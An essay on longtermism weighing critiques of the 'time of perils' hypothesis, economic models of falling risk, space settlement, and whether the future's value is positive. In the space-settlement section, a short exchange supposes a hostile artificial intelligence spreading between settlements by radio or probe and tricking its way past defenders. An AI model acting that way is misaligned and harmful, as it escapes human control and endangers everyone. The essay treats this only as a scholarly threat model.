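Carl Sagan, the astronomer who in the 1990s described the time of perils, thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and would be fairly safe once its wisdom caught up. Ord agrees. Bostrom has written that an optimist could expect the "sanity level" of humanity to rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks.

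This reason for optimism comes closest to a belief in perfectibility, and *High risk, low reward* objects mainly that its defenders give few details. The trends Bostrom mentions are familiar and moderate, and Thorstad doubts they could lower the risk by a factor of a thousand or more. Ord has a more ambitious version, in which humanity as a whole acquires virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individual people don't improve. This isn't absurd, because a committee can be more cautious than any of its members. Ord's version also requires much less of human nature than Godwin's view did.

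Thorstad tests two of Ord's virtues, one of which is unity. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas a single country mostly cares about its own citizens'. But if a country with 5 per cent of the world's population united with everyone else, the number of people it cares about would grow only twentyfold, and for China and India, which each have over 15 per cent, less than sevenfold. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most about twenty times as important to large countries, which is far too little. His calculation leaves out how much safer unity itself could make the world. If there were only one army, for example, there could be no war between armies, whatever anyone cared about. But a world government could also become an inescapable tyranny.

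As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations or have held citizens' assemblies on their behalf. Thorstad accepts that such reforms help, especially with climate change, but doubts that they could persuade a largely impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the remote future. He expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. He seems right about great sacrifices, but it is less clear that safety would always require them, since Ord estimates that the world spends less on preventing its own technological destruction than on ice cream.

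### Economic growth that buys safety

The second reason comes from economics. As countries industrialise they usually pollute more, but many economists think pollution falls again once people are rich enough. A rich person gets less out of another car than a poor person does, and has more to lose from a ruined environment. Pollution plotted against income then forms an upside-down U, which economists call an environmental Kuznets curve.

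Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk could follow the same curve. In his model, as Thorstad presents it, one part of the economy produces consumption goods, C, and another produces safety, H. The risk at any time is

δ × C<sup>ε</sup> × H<sup>−β</sup>,

where δ, ε and β are constants. More consumption raises the risk and more safety lowers it. If ε and β are both 1, for example, and consumption doubles while safety output quadruples, the risk halves. Aschenbrenner proves that if people allocate their resources in the best way, and if consumption doesn't create danger much faster than safety spending removes it, the risk may rise for a while but then shrinks exponentially towards zero.

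If the risk fell exponentially, starting at 20 per cent this century and halving every century after that, humanity would have about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Nobody in this model has to become wiser or kinder, because people pay for safety to protect themselves, as they do when they buy smoke alarms.

Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but raises several objections. Most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from new technology, such as the ability to engineer viruses, rather than from consumption. Technology also helps produce both consumption and safety, so he sees no reason to expect Aschenbrenner's proof to still work if technology replaced consumption in the formula. This shows that the proof doesn't cover the most important risks, but it doesn't show that those risks behave differently.

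He also points out that safety research can itself be dangerous. The only full protection against a large asteroid is the ability to deflect it, but anyone with that ability can also push an asteroid towards the Earth. Ord and other pessimists therefore think that developing this technology would be a mistake. Finally, people don't allocate resources in the best way. Every country benefits when another pays for protection against extinction, so each has a reason to let others pay, and politicians facing an election have little reason to spend money on the remote future.

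A commenter on Thorstad's Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought he made too much of how far risk would have to fall. The commenter argued that engineers routinely make computers, aircraft and rockets thousands of times less likely to fail, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, and nobody will be able to study an extinction. Anyone who wants to cause one will also be looking for ways around the safeguards.

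### Technology that ends the danger

The third reason is that some future invention might end the dangerous period. Bostrom has suggested that advanced artificial intelligence could do this by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is understandable, but it is a large omission, since Ord estimates that artificial intelligence accounts for more than half of this century's existential risk. People may not survive the transition to such machines, but if they get through it safely, much of the danger may be over.

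Risk could also fall if people run out of important things to invent. A commenter on Thorstad's post suggested that there may be only so many, in which case the risk from new inventions must eventually subside. This follows from Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. But old inventions remain dangerous. People have had nuclear weapons since 1945, and the risk of nuclear war continued after physicists had finished designing them.

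Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would reduce the main risks soon enough. Rendall (2024) disputes this in *Space settlement and the time of perils*.

### What background risk does to a real estimate

In his later paper, Thorstad shows how these points affect a published calculation. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its present level. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, a population of ten billion would live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. If the risk is 2 per cent per century, the highest of their estimates, the spending saves a year of life for about 12.5 cents.

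Thorstad identifies two mistakes in this estimate. First, it ignores background risk, meaning all the other ways humanity could go extinct. Preventing a plague adds fewer years of life if a war is likely to kill everyone a few centuries later. With a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. Second, it assumes that the spending lowers the biological risk in every century for a million years, when people today can mainly affect their own century. If the spending lowers only this century's risk, the cost is $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so a project that had looked 800 times as good as those charities now looks worse than them.

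He then identifies a third mistake, which would remain even if the risk fell. Longtermists often assume that the Earth will have as many people as it could support. But women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries they have fewer than the two or so needed to keep the population steady. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> is several hundred thousand times as many. Thorstad warns that these projections are uncertain, and it would be rash to assume that the average will stay at 1.66 until nobody is left. Still, a defender of the argument needs some reason to expect that the population will recover and stay high.

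The first two corrections depend heavily on the risk staying high. If the total risk fell to 1 in 10,000 after this century, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's project would cost about 20 cents per year of life even if the project reduced only this century's risk.

The astronomical value thesis may need risk to fall, but a large programme to reduce existential risk could be worth its cost even if risk never falls in later centuries. A century with ten billion people contains 10<sup>12</sup> years of life. Cutting this century's total risk by a tenth adds 0.1v in the simple model, which is equivalent to 10<sup>11</sup> years of life. At $100 per year of life, that would justify spending up to $10 trillion. Thorstad accepts that such work could turn out to be quite valuable.

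### Whether a modest credence is enough

The best reply to Thorstad is that the argument doesn't require anyone to predict a time of perils. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that the risk might stay high for ever, but thinks this is far from certain. He concludes that we should spread our credence over several possibilities, including some in which the risk falls and stays low. In a later post he argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Showing only that a time of perils is unlikely therefore doesn't refute the argument.

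The reply is easy to test. Let p be the credence that the risk falls from 20 per cent to a low level straight after this century, and suppose that otherwise it stays at 20 per cent for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds the following:

| Credence p | If the later risk is 1 in 10,000 | If the later risk is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20v | 20,000v |
| 0.01 | 2.1v | 2,000v |
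| 0.001 | 0.3v | 200v |
| 0.0001 | 0.12v | 20v |
| 0.000001 | 0.1v | 0.3v |

With a credence of 1 per cent in the smaller fall, the project is worth 2.1v, which is 21 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay high. Chappell is right that this matters, and that calling the evidence for a time of perils "inconclusive", as Thorstad does in his published paper, isn't enough to set it aside. But 2.1v is hardly astronomical. A 1 per cent credence gives an enormous value only in the right-hand column, where humanity can expect to last about a billion years after this century. That is a much stronger claim, and it probably deserves a lower credence.

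Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies that a probability of 1 per cent may be far too high. The versions of the hypothesis that produce very high values combine four claims: the risk is now strikingly high, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and it will stay low for a million or even a billion years. Suppose the first claim has a probability of one half and, given the claims before it, the second has a probability of one fifth, the third one tenth and the fourth one hundredth. The probability that all four are true is then 0.0001. At that probability, in the left-hand column of the table, the time of perils would contribute less to the project's value than the possibility that the risk never falls.

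He adds that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. In his "time of carols", somebody ties up everyone who will ever live and makes them listen to Christmas songs. He would give this a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>, and he thinks defenders need an argument for treating the time of perils differently. They also can't answer every objection by relying on a 1 per cent credence, because doing so for six independent claims leaves a one in a trillion chance that all six are true.

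Chappell answered in the comments that his numbers were only illustrations and that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils. He seems clearly right about this, because nearly everybody wants to avoid extinction and many people will work to prevent it, while hardly anybody wants the time of carols. "The risk falls and stays low" also covers far more possible futures than the time of carols does. But Thorstad is right that somebody still has to argue for a number.

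The most useful attempt to do so came from another commenter on his earlier post. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk per century must have been low for most of that time. If it is high now, it has already changed dramatically once. The two main possibilities are that it stays high until we go extinct and that it comes down again, and the commenter saw no reason to think the first much more likely. The commenter asked readers to imagine waking in the forty-first century after a long sleep, and doubted that they would expect the world to be as dangerous as it is today.

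Others replied that the risk might also keep rising, drift at random, or swing up and down over thousands of years, and that none of these would give humanity a long safe future. Anyone who woke in the forty-first century would know that people had survived until then, which is evidence that the danger had been lower than they feared. The commenter admitted that overlooking the swings had been a considerable mistake. He now thought that such general reasoning might justify 90 per cent or even 99.9 per cent confidence that no time of perils will occur, but not much more. If he is right, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth between 0.3v and 20v when the later risk is 1 in 10,000, and between 200v and 20,000v when it is 1 in 10 million.

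## Whether the argument needs humanity to settle space

Some people expect existential risk to fall once humanity spreads to other planets, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. Settling space also matters to the case for reducing existential risk because a humanity spread over many worlds would include far more people, and a catastrophe now would prevent all of them from existing. A person can accept one of these ideas and reject the other. Someone might think Mars would be useless as a refuge and still believe our descendants will fill the galaxy in a million years.

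### How many people space would add

Nick Bostrom's calculation of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives assumes that everyone stays on Earth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he estimated how many lives there could be if people settled space. He assumed that one star in ten has a planet people could live on, perhaps after altering its climate, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. Each planet would then have 10<sup>16</sup> lives, and all the planets within reach of ships travelling close to the speed of light would have about 10<sup>35</sup>. The figure of 10<sup>52</sup> lives in his 2013 article also assumes that most future minds run on computers.

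Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give a more cautious set of figures, which multiply how long civilisation lasts by how many people live in each century:

| Future | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
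| Solar System | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

Their figure for the Earth is a hundredth of Bostrom's, mainly because they assume humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species, instead of a billion. But their figure for biological people in the Milky Way is larger than Bostrom's for the whole reachable universe, because they assume civilisation lasts ten trillion years, with far more people around each star. These are estimates of what might be possible, and they change enormously with the assumptions.

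Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity won't settle the galaxy, since there is no known scientific obstacle. They don't predict that it will. They ask whether looking into the future and finding our descendants in many solar systems would be as surprising as winning the lottery. Even a credence of 0.01 per cent that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total. A credence of one in 10<sup>22</sup> would add 10<sup>14</sup>, as many as the table gives for the entire Earth-bound future.

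In *How many lives does the future hold?*, the source of these scenarios, Newberry (2021) estimates the expected number of future lives at about 10<sup>30</sup>. The estimate is still about 10<sup>28</sup> for someone extremely pessimistic about expansion into space.

So a person who ranks options by expected value needs only to admit some chance of settlement. But Pascal's mugger relies on probabilities like one in 10<sup>22</sup>, and anyone who ignores such small chances needs better evidence that settlement could happen. Greaves and MacAskill do not need to rely on so small a chance. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, they conclude that the expected future population is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. Neither of the Earth-bound futures in the table reaches that number, but a one in a thousand chance of filling the Solar System with biological people would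 be enough.

### Tarsney's steady and expanding futures

The table leaves out how long the benefits of a present-day project would last. Suppose people prevent an extinction this century, but a different disaster kills everyone 5,000 years later. From then on, the project makes no difference. Christian Tarsney calls such a disaster a nullifying event. If humanity instead died out this century, another intelligent species could later evolve and build its own civilisation, which would also be a nullifying event.

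Let r be the chance of a nullifying event in any one year. The chance that the project still makes a difference after t years is then about e<sup>−rt</sup>. Tarsney compares two futures. In one, humanity stays on the Earth and reaches a steady state, so every year has the same value, v. In the other, humanity keeps settling new stars in all directions. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the value of each year eventually grows roughly as kt<sup>3</sup>, where k is a constant. In a simplified version in which expansion starts at once, the project's effect is proportional to

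v/r in the steady state, and 6k/r<sup>4</sup> in the expanding future.

If the yearly danger halves, the steady-state project becomes twice as valuable and the expanding one sixteen times as valuable.

Tarsney then asked how small r must be for a longtermist project to do more good than spending the same money on helping people now. His thresholds are:

| Future | Chance of a nullifying event per year | Equivalent per century | Average wait for one |
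|---|---|---|---|
| Steady state on Earth | below 0.000000012 | about 1 in 830,000 | 83 million years |
| Expansion through space | below 0.000135 | about 1 in 75 | 7,400 years |

Tarsney thinks the threshold for expansion is near the top of the plausible range for r, so this model favours longtermism, though not conclusively. The steady-state threshold is much harder to meet, and *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an Earth-bound civilisation would probably face more danger than that threshold allows.

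Thorstad argued that the case for reducing existential risk needs the risk to fall steeply. If extinction is the only nullifying event, these thresholds imply that expanding into space would reduce the fall required but not remove the need for one. A constant risk of 20 per cent per century is too high even if humanity expands. The risk would need to fall about fifteenfold in that case, compared with about 170,000-fold if humanity stays on Earth. A later risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would be low enough if humanity expands, but far too high if it stays on Earth.

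Tarsney chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, they concern how easily people can reduce existential risk, how fast spacecraft can travel, and how many people will live in the future and how good their lives will be. Someone who thinks a given sum of money buys more safety than Tarsney assumes will get less demanding thresholds for both futures.

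### If humanity never leaves the Earth

Humanity has plenty of time on Earth. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord says that the planet will remain habitable for roughly another billion years, and that people who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long. A typical species survives for about a million years, though the horseshoe crab has survived for hundreds of millions.

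Greaves and MacAskill use distributing malaria bednets as their benchmark for helping people now. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars saves 250,000 people. If the Earth-bound future holds 10<sup>14</sup> lives, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction would save as many lives in expectation by lowering the risk by one in 400 million.

Real projects might do much better than that. If the biological risk is 2 per cent per century, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme would lower it by about one in 1.25 million for each billion dollars. With the Earth-bound figure, each billion would do over 300 times as much good as the same money spent on bednets. But if humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent in every century, the future shrinks to about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> lives, and each billion would do only a sixth as much good as bednets.

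The longtermist argument therefore doesn't need humanity to settle space if existential risk falls far enough. If neither happens, longtermists would need to find much cheaper ways of preventing extinction, or argue for preventing it on other grounds.

Natural risks also limit how long humanity can expect to survive on one planet. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits Earth with a probability of about 10<sup>−8</sup> per year. That risk alone equals most of Tarsney's steady-state threshold. Ćirković infers that, without extensive space technology, humanity can survive for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left. At the rate he cites, however, humanity would survive for 100 million years on average, which is a tenth of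 that time. The chance of lasting the full billion years would be only about one in 22,000, unless people learned to deflect asteroids.

### Threats that travel

Settling several worlds protects humanity well against disasters that strike them independently. If ten self-sufficient settlements each have an independent one in ten chance of being wiped out in some century, the chance that all ten die out in that century is one in ten billion. But if there is also a threat with a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone everywhere in that century, the total risk is about one in a hundred, and another thousand settlements would not noticeably lower it.

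Asteroids and supervolcanoes are local in this sense. In a passage Rendall quotes, Ord says that disease, war and tyranny are partly correlated across planets, so trouble on one makes trouble on the others somewhat more likely. He thinks a few threats would almost certainly reach every planet, including artificial intelligence that acts against human interests and vacuum collapse, a speculative event in which space drops into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

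Settling space would help most against natural disasters, which Ord considers far less dangerous than artificial intelligence. It might also help considerably with engineered pandemics, since a ship takes months to reach Mars and the settlers could turn it away.

Rendall accepts this for vacuum collapse but not for artificial intelligence. A hostile system could spread by radio only if somebody received the message, and he thinks some settlers would refuse to listen. They might have left Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from this very danger. Rendall admits that their isolation would probably be incomplete, as it was in totalitarian states where people secretly listened to foreign radio, and that a very intelligent machine might trick its way in. But settlers could use their own machines to guard against it, and only a minority of settlements would have to survive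 for humanity to have a long future.

A commenter on his post pointed out that a hostile machine could send a probe uninvited. Rendall replied that defenders might see the probe coming, and that the attacker would need a strange set of motives to hunt down a few hermits. The commenter answered that distance would offer little protection, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and that a machine trying to use every available resource for computing would have the same reason to attack Pluto as to attack an isolated tribe on Earth.

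Rendall also suggests that some settlements might survive because they had lost or given up modern technology. This seems unlikely anywhere in the Solar System beyond Earth, because people would need advanced technology to breathe. It would work only on another planet where people could live unprotected, and nobody has found one.

Settlements would also have to become self-sufficient before something else killed everyone. At Thorstad's constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has about a one in three chance of surviving for five centuries and a one in nine chance of surviving for ten. Rendall argues persuasively that settlement could eventually make some people very hard for a catastrophe to reach, but this only modestly supports the claim that the risk will fall soon.

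### War between worlds

Settlement might even make extinction more likely. Torres argues for this in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). The argument runs as follows:

1. People on different worlds will evolve, redesign their bodies and develop their own religions and political systems, until they are separate species that barely understand one another.
2. Groups that can't understand one another won't trust one another. Each will arm itself for defence, the others will see this as preparation for attack, and they will arm themselves in turn. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.
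3. On the Earth, governments can break this spiral by enforcing the law, but no government could do so across the galaxy. A signal takes about 20 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80.
4. Threats of retaliation won't keep the peace either, because with billions of civilisations about, the victim of an attack may not know who launched it.
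5. A peaceful civilisation may therefore decide to strike before somebody else does.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* inspired Torres's argument, worries about places much closer to Earth. In a passage that Rendall quotes, he compares a settled Solar System to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs." He suggests that energy beams might cross the inner Solar System about as quickly as a ballistic missile now crosses the Earth. He concedes that nothing so sudden is possible farther out, because the distances are too great.

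Rendall thinks distance would discourage wars as well as slow them down. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight, he says, because they have hardly anything to do with each other. The same might be true of distant settlements, though less so of neighbours who trade or compete for the same asteroids.

Ćirković goes further in his reply to Torres. He calls interstellar warfare an oxymoron, because attackers would have to carry everything across an enormous distance while the defenders had a whole planetary system to draw on. Attackers who wanted resources could take them from billions of undefended stars, and those who wanted converts could more easily send propaganda by radio. He also dismisses Torres's fear of weapons that destroy galaxies. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and the stars would take tens of millions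 of years to disperse.

These are strong arguments against wars of conquest but weaker ones against the pre-emptive strike Torres describes, which aims to remove a threat. Ćirković has a separate answer to that. He expects our distant descendants, who may no longer be biological, to lose the aggression and tribal loyalty that natural selection gave us. This is far more optimistic than most of the case for reducing existential risk requires. It comes close to a belief in perfectibility, and a critic could fairly call it utopian.

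His best point is that Torres lumps together very different kinds of settlement. Messages cross the Solar System in minutes or hours, and ancient empires put up with delays comparable to years or decades. Government becomes as hopeless as Torres says only across thousands of light years. But weapons would also have farther to travel, so the danger is greatest only if weapons work over distances too great for government. Within the Solar System, people could have both war and government, as they do now. Deudney's warning is therefore more pressing than Torres's, since people would settle the nearer planets first.

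A commenter on Rendall's post made a simpler argument that does not depend on hostility between worlds. If some invention could destroy every settlement at once, more settlements would mean more people who might build it. Suppose each settlement has a one in a million chance of building it in a century. The risk that at least one does is negligible with ten settlements but 63 per cent with a million. The argument holds only if such an invention is possible, and nobody knows whether it is.

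### Whether people could live there

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith doubt that anyone will build a self-sustaining city soon. Mars has little more than a third of the Earth's gravity, and nobody knows whether pregnancy would be safe there or whether children would grow up healthy. Its thin air gives little protection from radiation, and its soil contains toxic salts. Settlers would also have to keep a sealed ecosystem running for generations. When eight people tried to live in one in Arizona in the early 1990s, they went hungry, and the managers had to pump in oxygen. The Weinersmiths recommend many years of research before anyone attempts a large settlement.

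The science journalist Adam Becker is more dismissive. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), a polemic against Silicon Valley's plans for the future, he declares that we are not leaving Earth. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, quotes his most vivid argument. If an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago were heading for Earth, Becker would rather stay here than move to a Mars base of the kind Elon Musk wants. He reasons that everyone on Earth would probably die, but everyone on Mars certainly would once supplies from Earth stopped.

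Ćirković replies that Becker treats an early plan as permanent, whereas a settlement would depend on Earth at first and later supply itself. He compares Becker to a Sumerian engineer who sees that the first wheels are made of stone and concludes that countries without the right stone can never make their own. The comparison shows that a settlement might become self-sufficient, but not when, and a refuge that takes a thousand years to become independent would not protect anyone from this century's dangers.

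Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling settlement impossible and then warning that it will waste resources. But people can waste a lot of resources on something impossible, as the alchemists did when they tried to make gold.

Ćirković's earlier article, *The nutshell kings* (2022), has a better answer to sceptics who concentrate on Mars. Even if nobody can live there, people might live inside asteroids or in large artificial habitats. A rotating habitat could imitate the Earth's gravity, which would remove one of the Weinersmiths' worries. Its inhabitants would still need a reliable sealed ecosystem and shielding from radiation.

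He is less convincing when he compares delaying settlement with delaying action on climate change. He argues that waiting is dangerous because settlement makes extinction less likely, but that depends on how many of the main threats settlement would stop. For anyone who cares mainly about the size of the future, Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" suggests the opposite, since it argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding a delay of ten million years. A longtermist could therefore accept the Weinersmiths' advice to wait and still hope for a vast future in space.

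The physical barriers to reaching other stars look less serious over such periods. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, note that probes already launched will take about 100,000 years to travel as far as the nearest stars. They see no fundamental reason why later ships couldn't go at least ten times as fast, or carry people. Carrying people would be much harder, but they consider this a problem of engineering and will.

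### The empty sky

If settling the galaxy is possible, it is puzzling that nobody seems to have done it. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart concluded from this apparent absence that no other spacefaring species exists in the Milky Way. Wright and colleagues strengthen his argument by calculating that such a species could fill the galaxy in less than a billion years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old.

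The obvious alternatives are that interstellar travel is impossible, that other species aren't interested, that they haven't had time, or that they have come here and we haven't noticed. Wright and colleagues call some explanations of this kind a "monocultural fallacy", because one species staying at home or destroying itself in a nuclear war explains the empty sky only if every other species does the same. They also warn against reading much into the failure to detect alien radio signals, because astronomers have searched only a small part of the possible range.

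An empty galaxy therefore doesn't show that people can't settle it. The galaxy would look empty if intelligent life were extremely rare, in which case we have already passed the hardest step, but it would also look empty if many civilisations reached our stage and almost none survived much longer.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, argue that the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more people like us exist, supports the gloomier answer that expansion is rare and slow. If most civilisations expanded rapidly, they would soon fill the universe and leave little room for newcomers like us, whereas rare or slow expansion would leave room for many more.

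Let q be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand. Olson and Ord show that, under their assumptions, a person should divide her credence in each value of q by q itself, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Suppose she begins with equal credence in q = 0.5 and q = 0.01. Dividing gives weights of 1 and 50, so her credence in q = 0.5 falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. Her overall chance of expansion falls from about 25 per cent to about 2 per cent.

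She must divide the probability she gives each possible speed by the cube of that speed. If she had thought 10 per cent and 90 per cent of the speed of light equally likely as the practical limit, she should become about 99.9 per cent sure of the slower one. A perfect survey that found no expanding civilisations would cancel this change in her estimate of speed, but it would not restore her estimate of q. Only humanity's own successful expansion could do that.

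A low q could have a harmless cause, such as a preference for staying at home. But Olson and Ord show that the same adjustment applies separately to the chance of surviving and the chance of expanding after survival, so it also raises our estimate of existential risk. They admit there are reasons to doubt the self-indication assumption, and suggest that discovering a practical way to build very fast ships would count against it.

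A donor who relied on the same assumption to escape the doomsday argument can't simply set this result aside. The result is mainly bad news about humanity's chances of survival, and it does little harm to the argument from the size of the future. If the Milky Way could hold 10<sup>36</sup> lives, cutting the chance of filling it from 25 per cent to 2 per cent still leaves an expected 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> lives.

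Ćirković says that if other intelligent species exist, one of them will settle the galaxy unless we do. He means this as a reason for humanity to settle space, but it also implies that human extinction might not leave the galaxy unsettled. For someone who values any flourishing civilisation equally, our extinction would then be a smaller loss than if we were alone.

### Tabas's objection to expansion

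Even if people could settle space safely, it might not be worth doing. In the 2023 essay *[To] the last [be] human*, Tabas attacks the moral case for space settlement in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks MacAskill and others have put the number of lives ahead of their quality. He says their argument accepts what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

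Tabas exaggerates when he says that the case would still hold if everyone in space lived the worst life imaginable. Someone who adds up well-being would count such lives as a loss, so more of them would make the result worse. MacAskill also includes a condition in the passage Tabas quotes, where he says that an astronomical future would be enormously important if its society were thriving. But Tabas is right that the large number of lives can make a mediocre future in space look better than an excellent one on Earth, as long as the lives in it are worth living at all.

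Tabas also asks what settlers would have to give up. Christopher Mason, a scientist who studied the astronaut Scott Kelly after his year in space, thinks that even a journey to Mars will require people to alter their biology. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, imagines uploaded minds spreading through the universe in swarms of microscopic robots. Tabas doubts that anybody wants this for their descendants, and finds it perverse to work towards a future we would think worse than our own. The objection applies most directly to the digital futures, which supply the largest numbers in the estimates by Bostrom and by Greaves and MacAskill.

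Tabas's last argument is that there is something unnatural about accumulating life without limit, as Aristotle thought there was about accumulating money. People judge whether they have lived well partly by looking at a life as a whole, which means a life that ends. Perhaps a civilisation also needs a possible end for its history to be meaningful. This is suggestive, but it gives no reason to prefer an early end to a late one, and a civilisation around distant stars could still end.

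Tabas doesn't reject every kind of space settlement, but he wants its defenders to show that it would give good lives to a finite number of recognisably human people. He also doesn't want civilisation to end now, because he hopes that future people will live better on Earth than we have. Anyone with that hope has reason to prevent extinction, even if nobody ever leaves Earth.

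## Whether the argument needs the future to be good

Tabas wants humanity to survive because he hopes people will live better on Earth than we have, but others expect them to live worse. In the formula Δp × V, V is the expected value a catastrophe would destroy, and it need not be positive. If it is negative, lowering the risk of extinction does harm, and a larger future makes the harm greater. Anyone who multiplies by 10<sup>16</sup> future lives therefore has to know whether the average value of those lives is positive or negative.

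### Better than nothing on average

Suppose extinction is worth 0, leaving aside the deaths of the people alive at the time, and humanity has three possible futures if it survives:

| Future | Value | Chance according to an optimist | Chance according to a pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | +100 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly better than nothing | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Terrible | −100 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
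| Average | | +10.5 | −9.5 |

The optimist's average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = 10.5, so she should want to prevent extinction even though she thinks humanity will probably have a mediocre or terrible future. Her conclusion rests on a much weaker belief than a belief in utopia, but it still depends on how good she expects the future to be. The pessimist, who differs from her by only ten percentage points on two of the probabilities, should regard survival as a bad bet.

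The optimist's result still depends on the possibility of an excellent future. If she thought the best humanity could do was +1, her average would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2. Someone who gives terrible futures a one in five chance needs a fair chance of an excellent future to make up for them. Someone who puts the chance of a terrible future below about 1 per cent needs the other futures to be only slightly better than nothing. So the more likely a person thinks the worst futures are, the more hopeful she must be about the best ones for the argument to work.

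It also matters which risk a project reduces. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too, of the kind Bostrom calls flawed realisation. A project that prevents only extinction makes such a tyranny slightly more likely, because it can happen only if humanity survives.

### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for a positive value

The most thorough attempt to show that V is positive comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an article that the Centre for Effective Altruism funded. They add up the welfare of all conscious beings, human or not, and count an extra happy life as a gain. They also assume that nearly all future beings will live in futures where humanity settles space, so they mainly ask whether settlement would be good. Their argument has five steps:

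1. If humanity spread life through space as it is today, the result might be good or bad.
2. Later generations will probably want some of the things we would want after careful reflection, and will hardly ever want the opposite. Settlement is therefore more likely to be good than bad.
3. If settlement would be bad, later generations might realise this and stay at home.
4. If humanity dies out, someone or something else may settle space instead, and would probably do it worse.
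5. Work that prevents extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes and encourages peace.

The evidence about human lives today is fairly encouraging. In most countries, a clear majority of people say they are happy, and in an American study that sampled people's feelings during the day, the average rating was 65 out of 100. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that people may overrate their own lives, and that the agony of the worst-off could outweigh the contentment of everyone else.

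Animals make the total much harder to judge. For every living person there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most farmed animals probably have lives not worth living. There are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders per person. Many of these species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die painful deaths soon after birth.

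Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a mathematical model of settlement that includes all these creatures. The total was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a fruit fly about 140,000, so a fly counts for about 1/600,000 as much as a person under the first formula and 1/800 as much under the second. Nobody knows which formula is right, if either is, and the model depends on guesses about insect welfare and whether people will one day help wild animals.

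### The weakest step

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about later generations' preferences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the range of things a being could want is vast, so a being whose values differ from ours will probably be indifferent to what we care about, not hostile to it. A machine that wanted only to make paper clips would neither value human happiness nor oppose it. They argue that some people in the future will try to create happiness and far fewer will try to create misery. Deliberate effort should also achieve more than accident, so if future people can design minds, those who set out to make happy ones could produce far more happiness from the same resources than others would produce misery by neglect.

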